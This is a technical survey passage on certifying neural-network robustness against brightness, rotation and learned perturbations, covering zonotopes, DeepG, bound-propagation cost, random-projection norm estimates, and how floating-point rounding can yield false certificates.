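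Limiting G greatly reduces accuracy. The limited networks classified 63% to 67% of SST-2 validation sentences correctly, compared with 86% to 89% for normally trained networks of the same kind. Always giving the same answer would score 55.7%. However, LipsLev could not verify any sentence for the normally trained networks.

The experiments used networks with one convolutional layer, and the method does not extend directly to Transformers. Self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Most Transformers also group characters into tokens first, and the method cannot yet bound how sensitive this step is to edits. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text, can also certify insertions and deletions, but its guarantees hold only with high probability.

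## Sets described by a few parameters: brightness, rotation and latent codes

When the light dims or a camera tilts, almost every pixel of an image changes, but one or two numbers describe the whole change. A box that bounds each pixel separately contains all the resulting images, but it also contains images whose pixels vary independently. A verifier can get much tighter bounds by using the few parameters as its variables.

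### Linear families

In the simplest case, the image depends linearly on the parameters. The perturbation set contains every x0 + Gz, where z is a vector of k parameters with ‖z‖_p ≤ ε. The matrix G has one row per feature and one column per parameter, and each column lists how much the features change when that parameter rises by 1. By the rule for linear images in the section on general rules, the parameters have the coefficient vector Gᵀa, so the dual norm gives the exact lower number

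a·x0 + b − ε‖Gᵀa‖_q.

A brightness shift adds the same amount to every feature, so G is a single column of ones and Gᵀa is the sum of the coefficients. In the three-feature example, a = (2, −3, 6) and the sum is 5. A shift of at most 0.1 lowers the bound by 0.5, from 1.0 to 0.5, while an l-infinity ball with ε = 0.1 lowers it by 1.1, to −0.1. (Both figures ignore the valid pixel range.) The brightness shift lowers the bound less because it moves all three features in the same direction, so their effects partly cancel, whereas the ball lets the second feature rise while the other two fall.

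Contrast can be a second parameter. Multiplying every feature by 1 + s adds s·x0 to the image, so the new column of G is x0. In the example, a·x0 = −0.2, so a contrast change of at most 10% adds only 0.02 to the loss. If brightness and contrast vary independently, the total loss is 0.52.

A brightness shift of at most ε moves the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron by at most ε times the absolute value of the sum of its weights. Neurons that detect edges tend to have positive and negative weights that nearly cancel, so their pre-activations barely move and fewer of their ReLUs are unstable.

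### Tilted ellipsoids and zonotopes

If z lies in an l-2 ball, the set is an ellipsoid whose axes usually do not line up with the features. For example, suppose the first two features mostly rise and fall together, so that G has the columns (0.1, 0.1, 0) and (0.01, −0.01, 0), with ‖z‖_2 ≤ 1. Then Gᵀa = (−0.1, 0.05) and the loss is about 0.11. The smallest disc around this ellipse has a radius of 0.14 and gives a loss of 0.51, because it is ten times too wide in the ellipse's narrow direction. Chiu and colleagues show that, for the ellipsoids the original SDP-CROWN uses inside a network, the excess width in the worst direction is the largest factor by which the suitably rescaled weight matrix stretches a vector, divided by the smallest.

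If each parameter has its own interval instead, the set is a zonotope. It contains every c + Ge, where c is the center and each entry of e, called a noise symbol, lies between −1 and 1. The lower number is a·c + b − ‖Gᵀa‖_1. For a single feature, this reduces to the rule in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) that the feature's range is its center plus or minus the l-1 norm of its row of G.

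Zonotopes suit networks because a linear layer turns one zonotope into another. To get the new zonotope, the verifier multiplies c and G by the weights, then adds the biases to the center. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) notes that a linear layer generally does not turn a box into another box, so the verifier has to enclose the result in a new one. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), zonotopes came from a 2005 paper by Girard on systems that mix continuous and discrete behaviour, and Gehr and colleagues first applied them to neural networks in 2018.

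A ReLU does need a relaxation. For a pre-activation z between −2 and 2, the ReLU lies between the parallel lines 0.5z and 0.5z + 1, so its output is 0.5z + 0.5 + 0.5e for some new symbol e. In the small network from the first section, the pixels are the symbols e1 and e2, and the two ReLUs add e3 and e4. This gives

z3 = 1 + e1 + 0.5e3 + 0.5e4,

which is at most 3, as with the backward pass. Its lowest value is −1, which is worse than the 0 from IBP. Each unstable ReLU adds a symbol, so verifiers often eliminate some symbols along the way to save time.

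A classical zonotope cannot represent an l-2 ball exactly, since all its symbols vary independently. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, introduce the multi-norm zonotope, in which different symbols obey different norms. If z describes the change to the input, with ‖z‖_2 ≤ ε, and e holds the errors from the relaxations, the set contains every c + Gz + He. The two groups vary independently, so their losses add:

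a·c + b − ε‖Gᵀa‖_2 − ‖Hᵀa‖_1.

For the two-ReLU function from the section on loose bounds, on the disc of radius 1, a classical zonotope gives a lower bound of −2 and a multi-norm zonotope gives −1.707. The true minimum is −1.414. The multi-norm bound is still loose because the two error symbols can take their worst values together.

Bonaert and colleagues built a verifier for Transformers on this set and reported certified radii 28 times as large, on average, as the previous best. The verifier also handled long texts in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking each version of these texts separately would take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

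Parameters can also depend on one another. Write e1 for brightness and e2 for contrast in the three-feature example, each scaled so that 1 stands for a change of 0.1. The linear bound is then 1 + 0.5e1 − 0.02e2, with a minimum of 0.48. If a camera always changes both settings together, so that e1 = e2, the minimum rises to 0.52. A multiplier handles this constraint, as it did for linear constraints on the pixels. Subtracting λ(e1 − e2) from the linear bound changes its minimum to

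1 − |0.5 − λ| − |λ − 0.02|.

Any λ from 0.02 to 0.5 gives the exact answer. Winninger and colleagues use this dual bound for zonotopes that have linear constraints and some symbols restricted to −1 and 1. Such sets need not be convex, and computing their exact bounds can take exponential time. The dual bound is faster, but its formula is the same whether a symbol can take only those two values or any value from −1 to 1. It therefore loses the extra precision of the two-valued symbols, and they warn that it may be far too loose.

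### Linear bounds for rotated images

Rotation, scaling and translation are not linear in their parameters. To compute a pixel of a rotated image, a program rotates the pixel's position back into the original image, where it usually falls between four pixels. It then averages the four values, giving closer pixels more weight. As the angle changes, the position moves along an arc, and the pixel value follows a curve with a kink wherever the arc crosses from one group of four pixels to the next.

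Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, bound each of these curves between two lines. Their system, DeepG, finds a lower line as follows:

1. It computes the pixel's value at some sampled angles. Linear programming then finds the line with the smallest average gap below these samples. This line may rise above the curve between samples.
2. It bounds the largest amount by which the line exceeds the curve. Within any short range of angles, the excess is at most its value at the midpoint plus half the range's width times a limit on the slope. DeepG keeps splitting the range with the highest bound until the result is within a chosen tolerance.
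3. It lowers the line by the bound from step 2, which makes it valid at every angle.

The upper line works the same way. With more than one parameter, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

In an example from Balunović and colleagues, the angle φ runs from 0 to π/4. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The first step gives the line 1.07 − 0.9φ, which touches the first and last samples. At φ = 0 the line is above 1, the maximum pixel value, so it is not a valid lower bound. The search finds an excess of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, and lowering the line by the sum of the two gives 0.97 − 0.9φ.

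To concretize, the verifier replaces each pixel in a·x + b with its lower or upper line, depending on the sign of the coefficient, just as the backward pass does for ReLUs. What remains is a linear function of the parameters, and the box rule gives its minimum. Suppose one parameter t runs from −1 to 1 and the pixels of the three-feature example satisfy

x1 ≥ 0.48 + 0.2t, x2 ≤ 0.52 + 0.2t, x3 ≥ 0.03 − 0.02t.

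Substitution gives a lower bound of 0.78 − 0.32t, which is at least 0.46. If the verifier keeps only the range of each pixel, it has x1 ≥ 0.28, x2 ≤ 0.72 and x3 ≥ 0.01, and the bound falls to −0.34. This bound is lower because the box combines the value of x1 at t = −1 with the values of x2 and x3 at t = 1.

The exact image set has only one or two parameters, so a verifier could in principle search it directly for the minimum of each linear bound, but it would need a new search for every hidden neuron. DeepG instead computes the pixel lines once for each range of parameters, and every later concretization can reuse them.

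Balunović and colleagues compared these lines with pixel-wise intervals. Both methods used the same verifier and the same split of the parameter range, and had about the same time to compute their bounds. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each method verified:

| Dataset and transformation | Pixel intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
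| MNIST, translation up to 2 pixels each way | 0% | 77.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling up to 20% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° with shearing up to 2% | 0% | 54.2% |

The networks were trained for this task on a combination of randomly transformed images and adversarial examples. For the MNIST translations, DeepG verified only 12.0% of images on a normally trained network. Random translations during training raised this to 46.5%, and adding adversarial noise raised it to 77.0%. The noise probably helps because the gap between a pixel's two lines acts like noise in that pixel during verification.

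The lines do not have to be very precise. For small rotations combined with scaling, 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01 were enough to verify 96.5% of images, and computing the lines took 1.2 seconds. Using 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 raised the share to 98.2% but increased the computing time to 46.1 seconds.

### Splitting the range of angles

A line follows a short stretch of a curve more closely than a long one, so verifiers divide the parameter range into pieces and verify each piece separately. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives a more basic reason to split. A single set of linear bounds cannot certify a range of rotations if the network misclassifies any image in the convex hull of the rotated images (the set of their weighted averages), and the hull of a wide range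 contains images that no rotation produces. For example, the average of a handwritten 1 tilted to the left and the same 1 tilted to the right looks like an X.

In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) made DeepG fast enough to use many small pieces. Their version, Super-DeepG, replaces two slow steps so that a GPU can process all pixels in parallel. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

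The first change removes the linear program. The best line below the samples must touch at least one of them, since otherwise it could be moved up. For a line through a given sample, the other samples limit the slope, and one of these limits gives the smallest average gap. In the example above, the slopes from the first sample to the later ones are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. A line through the first sample can therefore have a slope of at most −0.9 without rising above a later sample, and that slope gives 1.07 − 0.9φ again. The method calculates the best line through each sample and keeps the best overall. The second change replaces DeepG's repeated splitting with a fixed grid of angles, so the method can compute the whole correction in one pass.

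On MNIST with rotations of up to 30° split into 1° pieces, the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.40 seconds. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10°, it fell from 2,390 to 7.6 seconds. Part of the difference comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on a CPU.

The network classified 98 of the first 100 MNIST test images correctly. Super-DeepG verified 86 of those 98 (87.8%) with pieces of 6° and all 98 with pieces of 1°. A finer grid for the correction hardly helped.

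*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) follows the curve in another way, by using several lines per pixel. With pieces of 6°, this method verified 91% of the same images in 28 seconds each, compared with 86% in 1.1 seconds for Super-DeepG. Super-DeepG reached 98% in 0.40 seconds with smaller pieces, so using smaller pieces was more effective here than adding lines. The 28-second figure comes from the method's original publication, so the hardware may differ.

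*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) takes splitting to an extreme. It gives each pixel a constant interval and passes the intervals through the network with IBP, which is fast enough for a very large number of pieces. Cohen and colleagues ran this method on a CIFAR-10 network without the special training it was designed for, again with rotations of up to 10°:

| Method | Size of each piece | Images verified | Time per image |
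|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.002° | 6% | 0.57 s |
| Intervals | 0.0002° | 19% | 5.4 s |
| Intervals | 0.00002° | 23% | 44 s |
| Intervals | 0.000002° | 23% | 443 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 65% | 1.9 s |

The finest split divides the 20° range into ten million pieces. In exact arithmetic, the intervals would keep shrinking as the pieces do, so rounding error may be why the intervals stopped improving.

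On networks trained for interval bounds, both methods verified about 63% of CIFAR-10 images at about one second per image, although intervals still needed pieces about 60 times smaller. On MNIST, intervals were much faster, taking 0.002 seconds per image compared with 0.17 seconds.

Larger images remain hard to verify. On a Tiny ImageNet network without geometric training, Super-DeepG verified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°, taking 3.7 seconds per image. The interval method reached 10% before it ran out of memory.

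As with other input splitting, the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of parameters. For translations of up to one pixel in each direction, splitting each axis into pieces of width 0.2 gives 10 × 10 = 100 boxes.

### Transformations as extra network layers

Mohapatra and colleagues write the transformation as extra layers in front of the network. The enlarged network takes the parameter vector as input, so an ordinary verifier for norm balls can handle it without changes.

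Brightness and contrast need only one ReLU layer, even with the valid range. Clipping a value y to the range from 0 to 1 is the same as computing ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 1). Suppose the brightness of the three-feature example shifts by t, with |t| ≤ 0.1. The first two features stay inside the range, but the third starts at 0.05 and may reach 0. The linear bound becomes

0.7 − t + 6 ReLU(0.05 + t).

Its true minimum is 0.75, at t = −0.05. When t is lower than −0.05, the third feature stays at 0 and the other two together raise the bound again. The worst shift therefore lies between the ends of the permitted range.

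A backward pass replaces the ReLU with a lower line α(0.05 + t). With α = 1, the lower bound is 0.5, the same as without clipping. With α = 0, it is 0.6. With α = 1/6, the terms in t cancel and it is exactly 0.75. A verifier that tunes its slopes can find this true minimum, while the clipped l-infinity box gave only 0.2.

Hue, saturation and lightness are also piecewise linear when only one of them changes, so each needs one small ReLU layer. Mohapatra and colleagues compared these layers with two kinds of pixel-wise box, one with the same radius for every pixel and one with a separate radius for each. The table shows the average certified change for a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 neurons, over 200 test images with a randomly chosen rival class. Hue runs from 0 to 6 around the colour wheel, while saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1.

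| Change | Same radius | Separate radii | Extra layer | Extra layer with splitting | Smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Saturation | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

The box replaces one parameter with 3,072 independent ones. Keeping the single parameter made the certified change 12 to 47 times as large as the better box did. With splitting, the certificates for saturation and lightness came within about 8% of the attacks.

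Rotation is harder for this approach. An original pixel's weight in a rotated pixel is 0 at most angles but can rise to almost 1 within a narrow range, so a straight line bounds it poorly. With a single pass, the average certified rotation was 0.63° for one MNIST network and 0.006° for a CIFAR-10 network. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that good results would require about 40,000 pieces, each with its own backward passes.

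A technique called implicit splitting saves time. The verifier computes each neuron's pre-activation range separately for every small piece, then merges the ranges and draws one set of lines for all the pieces. The merged range is often much narrower than the range computed from the whole interval at once. With 100 implicit pieces inside each interval of 0.5°, the certified angle rose to 46.2° for the MNIST network and 14.8° for the CIFAR-10 network. The smallest rotations that fooled the networks averaged 51.4° for MNIST and 37.5° for CIFAR-10.

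Bounding each operation in a transformation separately loses precision at every step. Balunović and colleagues tested this by writing linear bounds for the individual additions and multiplications. For translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, these bounds verified 14% of images, while DeepG's linear bounds for the whole transformation verified 90%. For scaling of up to 4%, the figures were 23% and 75%.

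Super-DeepG combines the two approaches. It treats the whole transformation as one custom layer at the front of the network, with the sampled and corrected lines as that layer's linear bounds. CROWN runs its backward passes through the rest of the network and then through this layer, ending at the angle.

If an image can shift only by whole pixels, there are few enough shifted versions that a verifier can run the network on each one instead of computing bounds. Mohapatra and colleagues did this in less than 1.5 seconds per image. Testing each version does not work for rotation, because a harmful angle can always lie between two tested angles.

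### Learned perturbation sets

For fog, blur or a change in the direction of light, it is hard to write down a formula with a few parameters. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn one from pairs of images that show the same scene before and after a change. They train a generator g, a neural network that takes an image x and a short vector z, called a latent code, and outputs a changed version of x. The perturbation set is

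{g(z, x) : ‖z‖_2 ≤ ε}.

If g were linear in z, this set would be a tilted ellipsoid. For a real generator, it is curved and has no simple description in pixel space.

Since g is a network, a verifier can place it in front of the classifier, like a transformation layer, and run the backward pass down to z. Concretization then subtracts ε times the l-2 norm of the coefficients on z. The hard part is bounding the generator, whose activations also need relaxing. Chiu and colleagues mention latent codes as one reason to develop better verifiers for l-2 balls.

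Wong and Kolter certify their classifiers with randomized smoothing instead, adding random noise to the latent code. Their guarantee applies to the most common label over noisy versions of the code, not to a single run of the classifier.

With either method, the guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. Wong and Kolter therefore measure how closely the set approximates real changes. For each test pair, they search the latent ball for the code whose output is closest to the real changed image. The average error was 0.005 for twelve kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption on CIFAR-10, and 0.006 for photographs of scenes under 25 lighting conditions. They also prove that the error is small if the generator's training objective reaches a good enough value.

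Even with a small error, the classifier might classify the generator's output and the real image differently. A verifier could allow for this by adding a second change d to the output, with ‖d‖_2 ≤ δ. The two changes are independent, so the extra loss is δ times the l-2 norm of the coefficients of d. With the coefficients from the three-feature example, which have norm 7, and δ = 0.05, the extra loss would be 0.35. But δ comes from a sample of test pairs, so a new image may have a larger error.

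The radius ε also has to come from data. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, Wong and Kolter use 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the size of the latent codes for real corrupted images. A certificate at 3.9 leaves out about half of these codes, and one at 10.2 leaves out a quarter. Larger balls are harder to defend. A classifier adversarially trained on the learned set had 66.1% accuracy under attack at a radius of 3.9 and 55.6% at 10.2, compared with 17.8% and 10.1% for a normally trained classifier.

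## Cost, memory and rounding error

All the formulas for the last step use a coefficient vector that a backward pass has already produced. The backward pass usually takes far more work than the last step.

### Operation counts

Suppose a verifier needs m linear bounds over n input features. It stores their coefficients in an m × n matrix A, which takes memory for mn numbers. The table shows the work needed to turn these m bounds into numbers. For text, the input is a sentence of L words, of which at most δ may change. Each word has s synonyms and is represented by a vector of n/L numbers.

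| Step | Approximate operations for all m bounds |
|---|---|
| Value of each bound at x0 | mn |
| Dual norm of each row, or the box rule | mn |
| The t worst pixels | mn for the contributions, a few mn to select the t lowest |
| Word dynamic program | mn(s + 1) for the dot products, mLδ for the table |
| Worst patch position, with shared coefficients | mn for the contributions, 4mn for the window sums |
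| Each of P patch positions, with its own coefficients | P times the whole verification |

A selection algorithm finds the t lowest contributions in each row without sorting the rows, which would take on the order of mn log n steps. The window sums take 4mn operations because a running total adds one value and subtracts another at each step, first along the rows and then along the columns. Except in the last row of the table, the verifier uses each coefficient only a few times, or s + 1 times for text.

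In a fully connected network with K hidden layers of N neurons, carrying m bounds back through one layer multiplies an m × N matrix by an N × N matrix, which takes mN² multiplications. The margins of a ten-class classifier need only m = 9, but bounding the neurons of a hidden layer needs m = N, and every hidden layer needs its own pass through all the layers before it. The total therefore grows as K²N³, as *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* calculates.

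For an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons, computing the lower bounds on the hidden neurons takes about 2.2 billion multiplications, compared with 15 million for the nine margins. Evaluating all the hidden-neuron bounds at x0 and taking their l-1 norms adds 4.7 million operations, or about 0.2%.

Using IBP for the hidden neurons and one backward pass for the margins avoids most of this work. In the GPU paper's test on an MNIST network of this size with ε = 8/255, this shortcut took 0.13 milliseconds per image but verified none of 9,844 images. The paper's own verifier, GPUPoly, which also ran backward passes for the hidden neurons, took 9 milliseconds per image and verified 7,291. On a network trained for good IBP bounds, the extra passes gained almost nothing, with GPUPoly verifying 9,338 images and the shortcut 9,332.

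Memory can become the limit before running time does. A convolutional layer with 32 channels of 32 × 32 positions has 32,768 neurons. Their coefficients over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image take about 0.4 GB in 32-bit numbers. Partway through the backward pass, though, the coefficients are over the neurons of a hidden layer instead, and if that layer also has 32,768 neurons, they take 4.3 GB. Standard matrix routines ran out of GPU memory on networks with about 170,000 neurons.

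GPUPoly saves memory by storing only the coefficients that can be nonzero. If a neuron depends on a window of width w in one layer, it depends on a window of width (w − 1)s + f in the layer before, where f is the filter width and s is here the stride, the step between neighbouring filter positions. After three layers of 3 × 3 filters with stride 1, the window is 7 × 7, so a neuron has 147 coefficients over a colour image instead of 3,072. GPUPoly also drops neurons from the backward pass once their bounds show that they are stable, and processes the remaining rows in chunks if they do not fit in memory. With these savings, it verified a 34-layer network of nearly a million neurons in about 35 milliseconds per image. That network had been trained for provable robustness, which tends to leave fewer unstable neurons.

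### Estimating l-1 norms with random vectors

Training on verified bounds is even harder, because the program must bound every training image in every epoch and keep intermediate results for the gradients. Wong and colleagues reduced the computation and memory needed for l-infinity balls by estimating the l-1 norms without forming A.

Some quantities can be computed without forming A. When the upper and lower lines of each ReLU are parallel, A is a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices of slopes. The program can then find Av for any vector v by multiplying v by these matrices in turn, from the first layer onward. A single pass with v = x0 gives A·x0 for all m neurons.

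The l-1 norm of a row adds absolute values, so it is not a linear function of the row, and no single vector v produces it. Computing it exactly requires every entry of A, which takes n passes, one per input feature. The constant in the bound contains a similar sum over the unstable neurons of each hidden layer, which takes one pass per neuron. In the worst case, the total work grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons.

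The estimator replaces the n passes with r passes of random vectors. Their entries are independent standard Cauchy variables, which have density 1/(π(1 + x²)). These variables have two useful properties:

- If c is a vector of such variables, a·c has the same distribution as ‖a‖_1 times a single standard Cauchy variable. The characteristic function of a_i c_i is exp(−|a_i||t|), and multiplying these functions over all i gives exp(−‖a‖_1|t|).
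- The absolute value of a standard Cauchy variable is below 1 exactly half the time, so its median is 1.

The median of |a·c| is therefore ‖a‖_1. The program sends r random vectors forward to get r values for each neuron, then takes the median of their absolute values. It stores mr numbers instead of mn. An average would not work, because a Cauchy variable has no finite mean.

In the three-feature example, a = (2, −3, 6) and the true norm is 11. If r = 3 and the random vectors are (0.5, −2, 0.3), (1, 1.2, 0.4) and (−0.6, 3, −5), their products with a are 8.8, 0.8 and −40.2, so the estimate is 8.8.

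The sum in the constant has the form Σ l_j max(ν_j, 0), where j runs over the unstable neurons of a layer, l_j is the negative lower pre-activation bound and ν_j is the neuron's coefficient. Since max(ν, 0) = (|ν| + ν)/2, the sum equals

½(−Σ|l_j ν_j| + Σ l_j ν_j).

The first part is another l-1 norm, so Cauchy vectors with entries scaled by l_j can estimate it. The second part is linear and needs only one pass.

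For large r, the standard error of the median is about π/(2√r) times the true norm, or 22% for r = 50 and 16% for r = 100. Wong and colleagues measured the errors on a random and a trained convolutional layer and found that they were roughly normally distributed and shrank as r grew.

This accuracy was enough for training. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a small network trained with exact norms had a verified error of 4.48%, compared with 4.99% for one trained with 50 projections. Training with ten projections gave comparable results, used less than 700 MB of memory and took under a minute per epoch on one graphics card. Exact training of the same architecture had needed gigabytes of memory and taken hours. In a benchmark on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden neurons, while the estimator handled 4.2 million in 0.96 seconds.

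Training can tolerate these errors because it draws new random vectors repeatedly, so an error in one step does not persist in the next. Errors do not average out this way in a certificate. In the example with ε = 0.1, the estimate gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.88 = 0.12, which would pass the check, but the true minimum of the linear bound is −0.1. For odd r, the estimate falls below the true norm exactly half the time. Wong and colleagues therefore use the estimates for training and compute exact norms at test time, when the program no longer has to store gradients.

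They also describe a bound that holds with high probability. It uses the geometric mean of the absolute values instead of the median, multiplies it by a safety factor, and takes the largest of several independent estimates. A small MNIST network needs 6,572 estimates, and the bound holds only if all of them are high enough. For a total failure probability of 1%, their calculation uses ten estimates of 200 projections each and a safety factor of about 1.28. At the input, the ten estimates take 2,000 passes, whereas 784 passes would give the exact norm, so the method makes sense only for much larger networks.

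For l-2 balls, the random vectors can have independent standard normal entries. For such a vector g, a·g has standard deviation ‖a‖_2, so the root mean square of a·g over the r vectors estimates the norm. On MNIST with radius 1.58, the verified error was 56.3% with projections and 56.5% with exact norms.

Reducing m also saves work in training. Xu and colleagues do this with a technique they call loss fusion, which bounds the training loss as a single number instead of bounding one margin per rival class. According to auto_LiRPA's *Examples*, loss fusion makes training about 50 times as fast on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

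### The perturbation interface in auto_LiRPA

auto_LiRPA is the software library that Xu and colleagues built for these calculations. It keeps the network and the perturbation set in separate objects. In auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start*, the user wraps the network in a `BoundedModule`, describes the set with an object such as `PerturbationLpNorm`, and attaches that object to the input. A call to `compute_bounds` then returns lower and upper bounds on the outputs.

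The perturbation class in auto_LiRPA has two main methods. `init()` runs before the bound computation and supplies the starting bounds on the input, including the range IBP needs for each feature. `concretize()` receives a coefficient matrix and returns the minimum or maximum of each linear function over the input set. The rules for passing bounds forward or backward through each type of layer are in a separate part of the library.

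To add a new set, a user supplies these two methods, `init()` and `concretize()`, and leaves the layer rules unchanged. For a patch on an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, `init()` would give every pixel the range [0, 1], since a patch could cover any of them. `concretize()` would apply the window-sum rule for patches. auto_LiRPA already has examples for l-infinity balls, few-pixel changes and word substitutions.

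A mistake in `concretize()` can make the ReLU lines invalid in every hidden layer. Random testing can catch some of these mistakes by finding a permitted input whose value is below the returned minimum, but passing the test does not prove the method correct. The method should also process many rows at once, and it must propagate gradients if the user wants to train on the bounds or tune the ReLU slopes.

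### How rounding can change the sign of a bound

A correct formula can give a wrong number on a computer because the processor rounds the result of each operation to a number that the floating-point format can represent. The 32-bit format (float32) keeps 24 significant binary digits and the 64-bit format (float64) keeps 53.

Suppose the last step adds these four terms from left to right in float32:

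−16,777,216 − 1 + 16,777,216 + 0.5.

The exact sum is −0.5. But 16,777,216 is 2^24, and float32 cannot represent −16,777,217, so the first addition rounds to −16,777,216. The second addition gives 0 and the last gives 0.5. The verifier would issue a false certificate because rounding has turned a slightly negative bound positive. Adding the two large terms first would give the correct answer.

Most linear bounds have much smaller terms, but the errors still add up. For a sum of n products, leaving aside extremely small numbers, the rounding error is at most

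nu/(1 − nu) × (sum of the absolute values of the products),

where u is 2^−24 for float32 with rounding to the nearest number. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is about 0.00018. If the absolute values add up to 100, the result could be wrong by 0.018, so a computed margin of 0.01 would prove nothing. In 16-bit arithmetic, u is 2^−11 and nu is 1.5, so the formula gives no bound at all.

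Outward rounding protects the verifier's own calculation by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding errors can only loosen the bounds. GPUPoly does this by replacing each coefficient with an interval, which doubles the memory, more than doubles the number of operations, and rules out the standard optimized libraries for matrix multiplication.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) instead widens each sum or matrix product by the amount given by the error formula above, which holds for any order of addition. It moves the results of basic operations outward by one representable number, and those of functions such as tanh by four. The allowance of four is based on tests, not a proof. With ten million random arguments per function, the largest error was one unit in the last place. The tests also showed that the library's square root was not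 always correctly rounded, so its results are moved by four as well.

### The deployed network

If the verifier rounds outward, its bounds hold for the network evaluated in exact arithmetic. The deployed network also rounds, so its output can differ from the exact one.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can produce false certificates. They dimmed images until the exact verifier MIPVerify could only just prove them robust, then searched for a nearby image that the actual program classified differently. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases (64 images, each tried with five implementations of the same convolution).

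CROWN's looser bounds gave it some protection. It verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. But Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN's certificate was false. They warn against verifying a slightly larger ε as a safety margin, because someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, extended this to verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly. They constructed MNIST classifiers whose answers depend on the precision or order of the calculations. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. None of the ten verifier configurations they tested, including versions of β-CROWN and DeepPoly, detected the problem in this network or in another whose answers depend on the order of addition. The order-dependent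 network, however, behaved normally in all eight computing environments they tried.

Interval bounds cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations. But the order can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of images processed together, and on some systems it varies from run to run. GPUPoly is meant to cover every order by widening the terms of each sum, but Szász and colleagues prove that the widening technique it is based on can miss possible outputs. The error formula above holds for every order, but it requires a known precision and standard rounding rules.

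A formally verified program can also issue false certificates. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a certifier that uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof. The certifier compares the margin with Gρ, where G bounds how fast the margin can change and ρ is the l-2 radius. Murray found float32 counterexamples for all three networks tested, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, a search found none for ordinary test images.

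The result changed when Murray added large constants, which cancel in exact arithmetic, to the MNIST network. The network's test accuracy stayed at 98.3%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those certified images, the search found an image within the radius that received a different label. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of them.

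A larger G cannot fix this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's method therefore requires the margin to exceed Gρ + E, where E bounds the effect of rounding at x0 and everywhere else in the ball. The table shows how much this reduces verified accuracy in float32, with GPUPoly for comparison.

| Dataset | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, float32 |
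|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.4% | 17.5% | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3% | 3.0% | 36.0% | 17.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.5% | 52.1% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.5% | 0.7% | 71.3% | 68.3% |

GPUPoly had to verify only an l-infinity box inside each l-2 ball, so the two methods cover different sets and the useful comparison is the drop within each method. GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding to every product, and these allowances grow through the layers, whereas Murray's method subtracts one total from the margin. The figures also favor GPUPoly, because Murray modified it to leave out some float32 errors. The released single-precision version of GPUPoly verified 90.5% on MNIST and at most 0.02% on each of the other datasets.

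In float64, accounting for rounding did not reduce the number of images either method verified. On CIFAR-10, Murray also regained some of the verified accuracy lost in float32, raising it from 17.0% to 27.5%, by running the network once in float64 to measure the actual rounding error at x0 and the size of the hidden layers' values.

Most current verifiers do not account for rounding in the deployed network. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum among those that assume exact arithmetic in both the network and their own calculations. Szász and colleagues view CROWN-type methods more favourably, describing them as sound for the network computed in exact arithmetic.

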